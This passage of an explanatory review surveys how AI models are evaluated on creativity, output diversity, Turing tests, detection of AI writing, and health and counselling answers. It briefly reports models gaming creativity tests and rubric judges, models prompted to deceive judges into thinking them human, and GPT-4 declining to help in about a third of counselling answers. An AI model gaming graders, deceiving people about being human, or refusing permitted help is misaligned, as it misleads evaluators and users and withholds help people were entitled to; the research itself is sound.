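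There are good reasons to doubt that these tests measure creativity well, so flat scores may not be strong evidence that models have stopped becoming more creative.

A model may do well on a creativity test by remembering good answers. The Alternative Uses Task dates from 1960, and Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues warn that chatbots may draw on test materials published online. Haase and colleagues suggest that familiarity with the task could explain why all the models they tested did well on it. Researchers could reduce this problem by choosing objects that no published test has used.

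The Divergent Association Task is easy to game. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* used a newer map of word meanings and found that no family of models outscored nouns drawn at random from a dictionary. Telling models to maximise their score usually raised it. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, a simple program that picks words by how far apart they are in meaning scored 94.1, compared with 81.1 for the average model.

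*Beyond Divergent Creativity* proposes a version of the test on which random words can't score well. It gives a cue word and asks for words that are related to the cue but different from each other. If the cue is "rock", good answers would include "guitar" and "geology", while a random noun would probably be irrelevant. Smaller models generally scored higher on this version than more advanced ones, which stayed closer to the cue. A developer who wants relevant answers might consider staying closer to the cue an improvement, even though it lowers the creativity score.

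High scores on these tests are also a weak guide to creative work. Among people, scores on the Divergent Association Task and the Alternative Uses Task correlate at between 0.32 and 0.51. Alternative Uses Task scores correlate with people's reports of their own creative achievements at only about 0.2.

The link with writing looks stronger among models. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* compares scores on the Divergent Association Task with three creative writing rankings, before and after adjusting for general ability.

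| Creative-writing ranking | Correlation | After allowing for general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Arena (visitors' votes) | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Mazur's benchmark (model judges) | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| EQ-Bench (model judge) | 0.76 | 0.53 |

The Divergent Association Task therefore seems to measure something beyond general ability. But its two highest correlations are with rankings by model judges. A judge that gives unusual words higher scores would favour the same models as the test does, even if their stories were no better.

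### When every answer is good and all are alike

An originality score rates one answer at a time, so it doesn't measure how much a model's answers differ from each other. Hou and colleagues call this difference diversity and separate it from novelty, which is how far an answer departs from ordinary ones. A model can be high on one and low on the other.

Suppose we ask three models ten times each for the plot of a ghost story, and every plot earns 9 out of 10 for originality. Model A always writes about a lighthouse keeper who receives letters from drowned sailors. Model B alternates between that idea and one about a haunted tax office, and model C produces a new idea every time.

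One way to measure the variety of the ten plots is to group those that share an idea and count the groups. Another is to place the plots on a map where those with similar meanings are close together, then average the distances between all 45 pairs. The distances here are invented.

| Model | Average originality | Distinct ideas | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 0.05 |
| B | 9 | 2 | 0.47 |
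| C | 9 | 10 | 0.45 |

Originality scores don't distinguish the three models. The average distance between plots shows model A's lack of variety but ranks model B slightly ahead of model C. Model B's plots form 20 pairs that share an idea, at a distance of 0.05, and 25 pairs that don't, at 0.80, so the average is (20 × 0.05 + 25 × 0.80) / 45, or 0.47. Counting clusters is more useful here, but someone has to decide when two plots share an idea.

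Two well-known benchmarks take these approaches. NoveltyBench repeats a request, such as one for a riddle, and gives less credit for an answer that does the same job as an earlier one. It also scores quality, so a model can't do well by writing nonsense. Artificial Hivemind uses open-ended requests from real ChatGPT users and measures the average distance between a model's answers. It also compared different models and found that they often gave similar answers to the same request.

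According to *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, models with more general ability tend to be less varied on both Artificial Hivemind (correlation −0.59) and NoveltyBench (−0.32). No creativity test significantly predicted variety on either benchmark. A model can score well on a creativity test and still repeat itself. GPT-5.4 had the highest score on the Divergent Association Task, but 39 of its 40 lists contained the word "quasar", which might seem imaginative to someone who saw only one list. People repeat each other far less. In Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' data, their most common word, "car", appeared in only 1.4 percent of lists.

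In *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, Gwern suggests testing variety with a version of the telephone game. A model expands a summary into a story, summarises the story, expands the new summary and so on until the text stops changing. A model that soon starts repeating the same story gets a low score.

Sameness matters most when many people use the same models. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser gave some writers AI-generated ideas for their stories. According to Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, these stories were rated higher for creativity and writing than stories by people working alone, but were also more like one another. A test that scores each story separately would record the higher ratings but miss the loss of variety.

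### Whether models are becoming more alike

Patel and colleagues compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They gave each model the Alternative Uses Task and 100 open-ended requests from real users, then measured the distance between answers from different companies' models released around the same time. The average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the Alternative Uses Task, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on the real requests. The researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different models representing each company, and the trend was downward every time.

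Some of that decline may come from presentation, because these distances can reflect layout and length as well as ideas. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) describes a pilot in which one model appeared to have the most unusual content only because its answers were wordy and formatted differently. The paper also cites a reanalysis of *Artificial Hivemind* in which 20 to 32 percent of pairs of truly different answers were close enough to count as similar.

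To avoid this problem, Parikh asked 105 models for one-word answers and counted exact matches. When the prompt was to name a tree, 95 percent of the answers were "oak". When it was to pick any word, 46 percent were "serendipity". "Oak" is a sensible answer, and the prompt didn't ask for an original one, but the models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories for which Parikh had human data.

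Parikh found no general trend across releases after allowing for differences between large and small versions of models, but GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional. GPT-6.1 Sol's answers were about 1.8 times as common among other models as GPT-3.5's. Claude models also became more conventional at first, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the most conventional of the 105 models. The fifth generation of Claude reversed this trend.

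These studies compare models with each other, but a model's answers can resemble those of other models and still differ from one another. When Bhat and colleagues asked 16 models for ten answers to each marketing prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from 2025, gave the most varied answers. The evidence that models are less varied than people is therefore stronger than the evidence that models are becoming less varied.

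### How training makes writing more predictable

Post-training turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. It often begins with supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Preference training may follow, in which the model learns from pairs of answers ranked by preference.

Post-training can improve a typical answer while reducing variety. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, five base models averaged 77.4 on the Divergent Association Task, and their post-trained versions averaged 81.4. But the average number of different words a model used across 40 lists fell from 296 to 97.

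Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found a similar narrowing in stories. They took seven versions of two small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from successive stages of training. Each version wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. The researchers then ran the stories through a base model from the other family and recorded the probability it gave each next token.

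Supervised fine-tuning made Zephyr's stories 24.9 percent less surprising per token by this measure, which means the typical probability of the next token rose from about 12 to 21 percent. After preference training, the stories were still 24.0 percent less surprising than the base model's. For OLMo-2, the reductions were 9.2 percent after fine-tuning and 7.0 percent after preference training.

In this experiment, most of the change came before preference training. Parikh also found that supervised fine-tuning moved models furthest towards the answers other models give. These results count against the explanation that AI writing is predictable because people prefer familiar text and models trained on their preferences learn to produce it. Preference training may still strengthen a model's own habits, because stories written after that stage scored as more familiar under each family's fully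 trained model. Both models are tiny by current standards, and larger ones may change differently.

Some of the lost unpredictability was probably of no value to readers, because base models can write incoherent stories. When Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to get less predictable stories from Zephyr, some of the stories were broken. A model judging creativity may not distinguish coherent stories from incoherent ones. When asked which of two texts was more creative, none of the post-trained models reliably chose a story over the same words in random order, and one chose the scrambled version 87 percent of the time. All of them reliably chose the story when asked which text was better.

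## Can people tell the AI from a human?

If models' writing has become predictable, people may learn to recognise it. Researchers test this by asking people to guess whether a text's author or a chat partner is human. These guesses can be marked right or wrong, unlike opinions about quality.

### Two versions of the Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a person in a typed conversation. In the two-party version, a judge chats with one partner, who may be a person or a machine, and guesses which it is. In the three-party version, the judge chats with a person and a machine side by side, knowing there is one of each, and picks the human. A machine's win rate is how often judges take it for the human.

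A win rate of 50 percent means little in the two-party version, because the rate depends on how readily judges say "human". A judge who calls everyone human would give any machine 100 percent. The machine's rate should be compared with how often judges call real people human, which can be well above 50 percent. In *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), listeners judged one speaker in each recorded dialogue and called real people human 87 percent of the time in English and 70 percent in Chinese.

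The three-party version removes this problem because the judge has to choose which partner is human. If the machine behaved exactly like a randomly chosen person, judges would pick it half the time, however trusting they were. A rate below 50 percent means that they can partly tell the two apart. At 70 percent they can also tell them apart, since reversing every verdict would make them right 70 percent of the time. They draw the wrong conclusion because the machine fits their idea of a human better than real people do.

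Judges who guess at random also produce a win rate of 50 percent. Researchers can check for guessing by including a program that attentive judges should recognize as a machine, such as ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

### The effect of a persona

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) analysed 1,023 chats of up to five minutes. The participants were 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific. They took turns being the judge and the human partner.

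| Model | Persona prompt | Win rate, students | Win rate, Prolific | Win rate, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With or without a persona, the prompt told the language models that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that they were human. The persona prompt also told them to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Adding the persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without any change to the model.

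The persona probably worked because judges paid more attention to manner than to knowledge. They made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. When they did consider knowledge, ignorance was one of the more reliable signs of a human. Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that models can appear human but are less able to work out how to do so.

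### Tests in Finnish and with passive judges

For *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) described the experiment to ChatGPT 5.2 and had it write its own instructions for passing as human. In May 2026, 36 people then played a three-party game in Finnish with no time limit. The researchers expected the model to fail, partly because models see much less Finnish than English in training. But only 17 judges identified the human, while 16 mistook the model for the human and 3 were undecided.

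Among judges who made a decision, the model's win rate was 48 percent. The sample is so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 33 to 65 percent. That range includes the 36 percent GPT-4.5 scored when it failed without a persona, so the Finnish result is only weak evidence that newer models can work out how to seem human on their own.

A win rate near 50 percent, like this one, may hide differences that a better judge could use, because good and bad clues can cancel out. Judges rated the answers after each question as well as at the end. When they relied on language, such as slang or a missing comma, they were wrong more often than right. They did somewhat better when they considered memories, feelings and personal tastes.

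*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) reports 72,191 tests of 37 AI systems. Many of the tests didn't involve conversation, since the six tasks included naming colours and predicting where people look in a picture. In the main tests, judges saw a finished answer or conversation and guessed where it came from, without questioning anyone.

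*Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, a 2025 preprint, reports that judges called the human side of conversations human 66 percent of the time and the AI side human 53 percent of the time. By that measure, the AI systems were fairly close to passing. But in a live three-party test with GPT-3.5 Turbo, judges picked the human every time. The judges could ask anything, and the researchers suspect that the model's refusals sometimes revealed it, because it gave being an AI as the reason. A Llama 3 model with its safeguards disabled fooled some judges, though less often in longer conversations.

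### Looking for a trend

The table shows the main results for OpenAI's models, including two earlier two-party results that Jones and Bergen cite.

| Model | Format | Role given to the model | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Three-party | Random personal profile | 0% |
| GPT-4 | Two-party | Persona | 54% |
| GPT-4o | Two-party | Persona | 77% |
| GPT-4o | Three-party | None | 21% |
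| GPT-4.5 | Three-party | None | 36% |
| GPT-4.5 | Three-party | Persona | 73% |
| GPT-5 | Three-party | Persona | 59% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | Three-party, in Finnish | Written by the model | 48% |

Models have almost certainly become better at imitating people since GPT-3.5. Jones and Bergen mention other three-party tests in which judges correctly identified older language models more than 90 percent of the time, so a win rate above 50 percent is a big change. But some of the gain came from better prompts. Jones and Bergen chose their persona and their two main models after trying five prompts on seven models.

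A trend is much harder to find after that. GPT-4o's win rate ranges from 21 to 77 percent depending on the format and the persona, a wider gap than any plausible difference between neighbouring model generations. Win rates also depend on the judges. With the same persona, Llama 3.1 won 65 percent of games on Prolific but 45 percent among students, who could ask their partners about campus life.

GPT-5 appears to have done worse than GPT-4.5, but its chats lasted 15 minutes instead of five. Llama 3.1 took part in both experiments, so its results help separate the effect of the longer chats from the change of model. Among Prolific judges, Llama's win rate fell by 9 points, from 65 to 56 percent. GPT-5's rate was 59 percent, compared with 76 percent for GPT-4.5, a drop of 16 points before rounding. If the longer chats lowered both rates by the same amount, 7 points remain unexplained. The margin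 of error on that difference is about 15 points either way, so these results don't establish whether GPT-5 imitates people better or worse than GPT-4.5. The persona may also suit GPT-5 less well, because the researchers chose it for its results with other models.

Even a perfectly repeated test would be hard to interpret once models pass 50 percent. A rise from 50 to 73 percent means that a model fits judges' expectations of a human more closely, but not necessarily that it behaves more like one. Those expectations may also change as people get used to chatbots. If judges improve as quickly as models do, win rates will stay flat.

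As with comparisons of writing, researchers could measure the trend better by testing an old model beside each new one under the same conditions. The old model should be one they can download and keep. Jones and Bergen had to replace GPT-4.5 in their longer test because OpenAI had withdrawn it.

### Recognising finished texts

General readers do little better than chance at telling whether a person or an AI wrote a finished text. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgments of news texts and could not reliably distinguish human writing from the output of any of six models, including small ones with about 7 billion parameters.

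These readers' ratings also show no clear progress between model generations. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) reports average ratings on a scale where lower scores mean more human-like. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.463 and the newer GPT-4o scored 0.498, with overlapping margins of error. If general readers already fail to recognise GPT-3.5's writing as AI-generated, their guesses can't show much improvement in later models.

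Some people do far better. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid nine freelancers to label nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words as human-written or AI-generated. Half the articles came from American publications such as *National Geographic*, and a model wrote a counterpart to each from its title, subtitle and approximate length. Nobody told the freelancers which answers were right.

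Four of the nine readers either didn't use language models or used them only for tasks other than writing. They flagged 57 percent of the AI articles but also about 52 percent of the human ones, so they did little better than guessing, yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. The other five often used models for writing and editing. They caught 93 percent of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the human ones. The majority verdict of these five was wrong on only one of 300 articles, some of which the researchers had altered to avoid detection.

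Nine people are too few to say how common this skill is. The researchers also looked for skilled readers, recruiting four more frequent users after one did very well in a pilot. But all four recruits also performed well, which would be surprising if the skill had little to do with experience.

The frequent users looked for formulaic sentences, vaguely optimistic endings and words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament". The other readers were wrong about what AI writing looks like. They were suspicious of any fancy word or neutral tone, and thought people were more likely than models to write grammatical sentences.

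Using chatbots doesn't seem to be enough to teach people to tell them from humans. In Jones and Bergen's chats, frequent users were no better at spotting the machine. Russell and colleagues' skilled readers regularly worked with model-written prose, so they had more chance to learn its patterns. A persona also hides many of those patterns, so this experience would help less in a Turing test.

The clues readers learn can stop working when models change. When Russell and colleagues switched from articles written by GPT-4o to articles written by the newer o1-pro, the five frequent users' average detection rate fell from 93 to 79 percent. The whole drop came from one reader, who caught 87 percent of GPT-4o's articles but only 17 percent of o1-pro's. This reader relied too much on informality as a sign of human writing. The others adapted, for example by noticing that people keep repeating "says"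 where models switch to "notes" and "explains".

### Detecting the models of 2026

The best evidence about the written style of 2026 models comes from software rather than human readers. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge who wrote a text, without web access or writing samples. Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97 percent of the fully AI-written texts in a collection of about 36,000 documents, and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts known to be written by humans.

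Different companies' models can also still be told apart by their writing, despite the evidence that their ideas are becoming more alike. Claude Opus 5.5 read stories, news articles and opinion pieces, and named the right company for 98 percent of those written by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It was much less accurate for other developers' models, and usually mistook texts by the Chinese model Kimi K3 for Claude's.

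The signs of AI writing go beyond vocabulary. In some of the test documents, people had written up a model's ideas in their own words. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as AI-generated in 98 percent of these documents, although they made up only a small part of the sample. Removing clichés from a text may therefore leave other signs, such as the choice and arrangement of events.

We can't infer from these results how well people would do, since a program may use patterns that no reader would notice. Nor can we infer that AI writing has become easier to recognise, because the detectors have improved too. On a smaller sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o was right about who wrote the prose 55 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for Fable 5.2. To learn whether models are losing their recognisable habits, researchers could give articles by old and new models to readers like the frequent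 users in Russell and colleagues' study, and record which clues they still find.

### Detection and quality

A fall in the number of experienced readers who can recognise AI articles would be good evidence that models were losing their most obvious habits. That would address a common complaint about AI writing, but it wouldn't show that the articles had become more accurate or interesting. Fine-tuning on an author's books let a model's writing evade a software detector and also made expert readers favour it, but a developer could evade detection just as well by adding typing errors, without improving the writing.

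In conversation, imitating a human can conflict with being useful. Someone who asks how to appeal against a parking fine wants a complete answer, but a judge would recognise that answer as a machine's because few strangers know so much. The slang-using persona would pass more easily and help less. Zhang and colleagues found a similar mismatch between two models that caption pictures. GIT scored higher than BLIP on a standard measure of caption quality, but BLIP was better at passing for human. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) describes a broader objection, made in a *Science* article, to judging AI by whether it can imitate or replace people.

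A recognisable style also doesn't mean that the writing is bad. Desai and colleagues also gave Fable 5.2 stories written by people and published after its training ended, and asked who wrote them. It was right about all 15 stories by authors with more than a million ratings on the book site Goodreads, but Opus 5.5 was right about none of the 91 by unknown authors. The models' training data probably included far more of the famous authors' work. Those authors' distinctive styles had not put readers off.

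## Rating health answers, counselling and empathy

More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). Researchers assess answers to such questions in four ways. They ask people to rate single replies, check replies against criteria written by physicians, watch how people decide what to do after consulting a chatbot, or measure whether patients' symptoms improve. The last two methods measure something closer to what patients want from advice, but they are slower and more expensive, so most evidence about new models comes from the first two.

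### Ratings of single replies

In 2023, Ayers and colleagues took 195 patient questions from an online forum and had clinicians compare physicians' answers with ChatGPT's, without knowing which answer was whose. The clinicians preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6 percent of evaluations, according to *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*. They rated 45.1 percent of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic, compared with 4.6 percent of the physicians' answers.

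Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed this and 14 later studies of perceived empathy. Thirteen of the 15 favoured AI, and the two exceptions both concerned skin conditions. Across the studies that the reviewers could combine, the average AI reply scored 0.87 standard deviations higher than the average human one. If ratings follow a normal distribution, the AI reply would win

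Φ(0.87 / √2) ≈ 73%

of head-to-head comparisons, where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given value.

Results varied widely between studies. Dermatologists beat ChatGPT by 0.99 standard deviations, while ChatGPT was 2.08 ahead of hospital staff who answer complaints. Most of the studies measured empathy with a single question, such as how empathetic the reply was. Only one used an established empathy questionnaire, and it found the smallest advantage for AI, at 0.15. Single questions may therefore exaggerate the advantage, which is a reason to be careful with the 73 percent, but that study used only four patient emails, too few to prove it.

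### Length, text and hurried clinicians

Chatbots write more than clinicians do, and raters may see longer replies as more caring. In one study in the review, full-length ChatGPT replies about breast reconstruction seemed more empathetic than clinicians' replies, but the difference was not significant when ChatGPT's replies were brief. As on Arena, adjusting for length could also remove real differences in quality.

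Longer answers don't always get better ratings. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, physicians outperformed ChatGPT at answering questions about medicines, though their median answer was 77 words long and ChatGPT's was 186. But the raters recognised almost every AI reply and may have marked some down for that reason. Beliefs about authorship affect these ratings, as they do with short stories. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* repeated the Ayers comparison with members of the public, who also preferred the chatbot. They rated replies as most empathetic when a chatbot had written them but the label named a physician.

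Written replies also leave out much of what clinicians do to show concern, such as nodding, leaning forward or changing their tone of voice. A doctor whose written replies are rated below a chatbot's might therefore be rated above it in a consulting room.

The human replies may be a weak standard even for text. Several studies took them from Reddit, where people answer strangers' questions for free, and clinicians answered their own patients with access to the patients' records in only two of the 15. Doctors answering messages between appointments also have little time to be warm. OpenAI's 2026 comparison gave physicians unlimited time and internet access, but no AI. A separate panel of physicians still rated the replies of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model that free users get, higher on every criterion. This suggests that lack of time isn't the whole explanation, but OpenAI was testing its own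 product, and the physicians may not have used the extra time.

### Clinicians and patients as raters

Clinicians can judge whether advice is safe, but patients can better judge whether it is comforting. When both groups rate the same replies, they usually agree on which are better. *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* took 100 questions from a German website where specialists answer patients, and had GPT-4 answer them "as if you were a physician". Patients rated GPT-4's empathy at 4.18 out of 5 on average and the specialists' at 2.70. Physicians who rated the replies also favoured GPT-4.

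The size of the preference is less consistent. In a study of questions about lupus, an autoimmune disease, rheumatologists rated GPT-4's Chinese replies 0.48 points above their colleagues' on a ten-point scale, while patients' ratings showed no significant difference. For the English replies, patients favoured GPT-4 by 1.32 points and the rheumatologists' ratings showed no significant difference, so one group's ratings can't simply replace the other's.

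In all 15 studies, the raters, including those who were patients, judged replies to someone else's question, so the studies don't show whether the people who asked would have felt understood.

These ratings show some signs of progress. GPT-4's average advantage over clinicians was 1.03 standard deviations and GPT-3.5's was 0.51, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the two models were mostly compared with different clinicians on different questions. One study did give both models the same cancer questions, and GPT-4 scored higher. By the time of GPT-5, ratings of this kind were becoming too high to show much further improvement. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, more than 90 percent of ratings of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies were favourable in nine of ten areas.

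### Counselling

In *CounselBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked 100 mental health professionals to rate answers to 100 real questions from CounselChat, a public forum where therapists reply to anonymous patients. Each question came with answers from three models and the therapist's answer that had received the most votes. Five professionals rated each answer without knowing its source.

The average ratings for overall quality, out of 5, were 4.29 for Llama 3.3, 3.28 for GPT-4, 3.26 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.60 for the therapists. Agreement on overall quality was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82. This measure gives partial credit for near misses, so it tends to run higher than the kappas for fiction. The professionals also judged that 14 percent of Llama's answers and 17 percent of the therapists' contained advice that only a licensed clinician should give.

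Ten of the professionals then wrote 120 new questions, 20 to provoke each of six faults. Five others checked the replies of nine models. The table shows how often each fault appeared in replies from three generations of OpenAI's models.

| Fault | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a specific medication | 5% | 0% | 47% |
| Suggests a therapy technique | 20% | 20% | 85% |
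| Speculates about symptoms | 15% | 45% | 60% |
| Is judgmental | 25% | 25% | 5% |
| Is apathetic | 70% | 20% | 15% |
| Makes unsupported assumptions | 40% | 35% | 15% |

Each figure is based on only about 20 replies, so a fall from 20 to 15 percent is not meaningful, but the rises in the first two rows are too large to be chance. GPT-5 seems to be more polite than its predecessors and to give far more clinical advice. Its average across the six faults was the worst of the nine models.

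Whether that is a decline depends on what one wants from a counselling reply. Li and colleagues count therapy techniques as a fault because a professional should tailor them to the patient, but someone on a long waiting list might be glad of a suggestion to try mindfulness. The professionals also disliked vagueness. In the first part of the study, GPT-4 declined to help in about a third of its answers and recommended seeing a professional, and the most common complaint about its low-rated answers was that they were unconstructive. A model can avoid the first three faults altogether by giving only vague answers. The raters are also hard to replace with models, because the model judges that Li and colleagues tried missed most of the problems the professionals had flagged.

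### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, replaces the overall rating with a separate rubric for each of 5,000 health conversations. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote the rubrics, and a language model generated most of the conversations from situations the physicians had listed. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for harmful or unhelpful content. A model judge decides whether the reply meets each criterion. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) gives the formula:

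score = (points for all criteria met, including negative ones) / (sum of all positive points)

Suppose someone writes that their father's speech is suddenly slurred and one side of his face is drooping, which suggests a stroke. Here is an invented rubric for grading the answer.

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call an ambulance at once | +10 | Met | Not met |
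| Asks when the symptoms began | +6 | Not met | Met |
| Uses plain language | +4 | Met | Met |
| Suggests giving him aspirin, which could worsen a bleed | −7 | Met | Not met |

Reply A scores (10 + 4 − 7) / 20, or 35 percent. Reply B scores (6 + 4) / 20, or 50 percent, even though it never mentions an ambulance. Different point values could reverse the order, so the result depends on how well the physicians assigned points to each criterion. The average score over thousands of conversations can rise even if a rare and dangerous omission remains.

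OpenAI found that the judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. That may be a modest standard, since *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) cites another medical benchmark on which physicians gave exactly the same score for a final diagnosis only 52.6 percent of the time. Some developers also train models on rubrics of this kind. As with fiction, a model trained this way may learn to get high scores from the judge without giving better answers.

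### HealthBench scores since 2024

HealthBench has two smaller versions. Consensus uses 34 criteria that several physicians validated, such as whether a reply refers an emergency to urgent care. Hard consists of 1,000 conversations on which the leading models of the time scored below 32 percent, according to a chart from OpenAI.

| Model | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |
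| o1 | 41.8 | 7.9 | 91.5 |
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 67.2 | 46.2 | 95.7 |

The same four models improved by 35 points, 46 points or 7 points, depending on the version. GPT-4o already scored near the maximum on Consensus, which suggests that models had learned the most widely agreed essentials by 2024 and have since added finer points. On Hard, the scoring raises any negative average to zero, so GPT-4o's actual average may be lower than its reported 0.0, and the improvement larger than it appears. But the Hard conversations were chosen because earlier models did badly on them, which was partly chance, and this makes later models look better by comparison.

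Models' answers can also be compared with doctors' own. In September 2024, doctors scored lowest when they wrote without a model's help, but they could improve a model's answers by editing them. By April 2025, unedited answers from GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored doctors. Checking whether experts can still improve a model's answers is a useful test because it doesn't depend on how well they write from scratch.

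The 2026 results are harder to compare. LLMReference's *HealthBench* lists GPT-5.6 at 55.6, or 57.0 after an adjustment for length, well below GPT-5's 67.2. GPT-5.6 may be worse at health questions than GPT-5, but its replies averaged only 1,764 characters, and a short reply has less room to meet every criterion. OpenAI may also have changed how it runs the test, which can affect scores. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised that model's HealthBench scores 19 days after releasing the model because it had configured the evaluation wrongly.

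HealthBench Professional, released in April 2026, covers work that clinicians bring to ChatGPT, including questions about patient care, paperwork and medical research. At least three physicians worked on each rubric. The scores come from The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

| Author of the replies | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.9 |
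| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the score rose by only 1.9 points, whereas putting GPT-5.4 in a product built for clinicians added 10.9. The smaller gain may understate progress in the models themselves. *HealthBench Professional* reports selecting examples that were difficult for OpenAI's current models, which lowers those models' scores more than the scores of older ones.

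The clearest sign of progress in 2026 comes from OpenAI's comparison with physicians who had unlimited time, because the panel also rated older models' replies to the same conversations. The panel preferred GPT-5.5 Instant to those as well, and found that it less often missed warning signs or failed to ask for information it needed. OpenAI also reports that, in real use, the share of health replies with a possible factual error fell by 71 percent in two months. Automated monitors flagged these errors, so the figure covers only errors that they can detect.

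### When people use the chatbot themselves

All of these tests grade a model's reply to a written conversation. They leave out the person who has to decide which symptoms to mention and what to do with the answer. Bean and other researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute and elsewhere included such people in a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Doctors helped them write ten scenarios, from a common cold to a bleed on the brain, according to Reuters (2026). The 1,298 British participants had to work out what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine.

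| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | about 95% | more than half |
| People using the models | under 35% | under 45% |

CancerConnect's *Are AI Chatbots Safe for Medical Advice?* reports that people with a chatbot did no better than the control group at naming the condition or choosing what to do. A user might leave out the decisive symptom, or receive the right answer among several and pick another. The models lost most of their advantage in naming the condition when people used them. They lost much less in choosing what to do, which matters more to a patient, because they weren't very good at that on their own.

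The participants were acting out scenarios, and someone with a real headache may notice and report more than someone reading about one. The three models also date from 2024, so the trial can't show whether people get more from chatbots now. A newer model that asks better questions could close much of the gap, and HealthBench rewards asking for missing information. Repeating the trial with one of the original models and a current one, using the same scenarios, would measure any improvement.

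When Google tried a chatbot with real patients, physicians watched every chat and never had to stop one on the safety grounds set in advance, although they corrected or added to as many as six (Live Well News, *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients*, 2026). The study took place at one hospital and had no comparison group, so it is better evidence about safety under supervision than about whether the patients benefited.

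### Whether patients get better

Therabot is a chatbot built to treat mental health problems. More than 70 specialists spent over 100,000 hours helping to refine it, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Nutrition*. Its developers tested it in a randomised trial of 210 people with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. One group used Therabot for four weeks, while the control group went on a waiting list. Eating-disorder symptoms fell further in the Therabot group, and the difference remained at eight weeks.

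Because the trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, it can't show how much of the benefit came from Therabot's advice. People who get a new treatment may improve because they expect to or because someone is taking an interest in them, and neither applies to people on a waiting list. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* therefore calls for trials that compare such chatbots with another active treatment.

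In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) ran a small trial of this kind. They assigned 147 adults who were not in psychiatric treatment to ChatMind (a therapy app), ordinary ChatGPT, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot were meant to have nine conversations over three weeks. Everyone filled in the PHQ-9 before and after the trial. This questionnaire measures how often people have had nine symptoms of depression in the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, so the highest possible total is 27.

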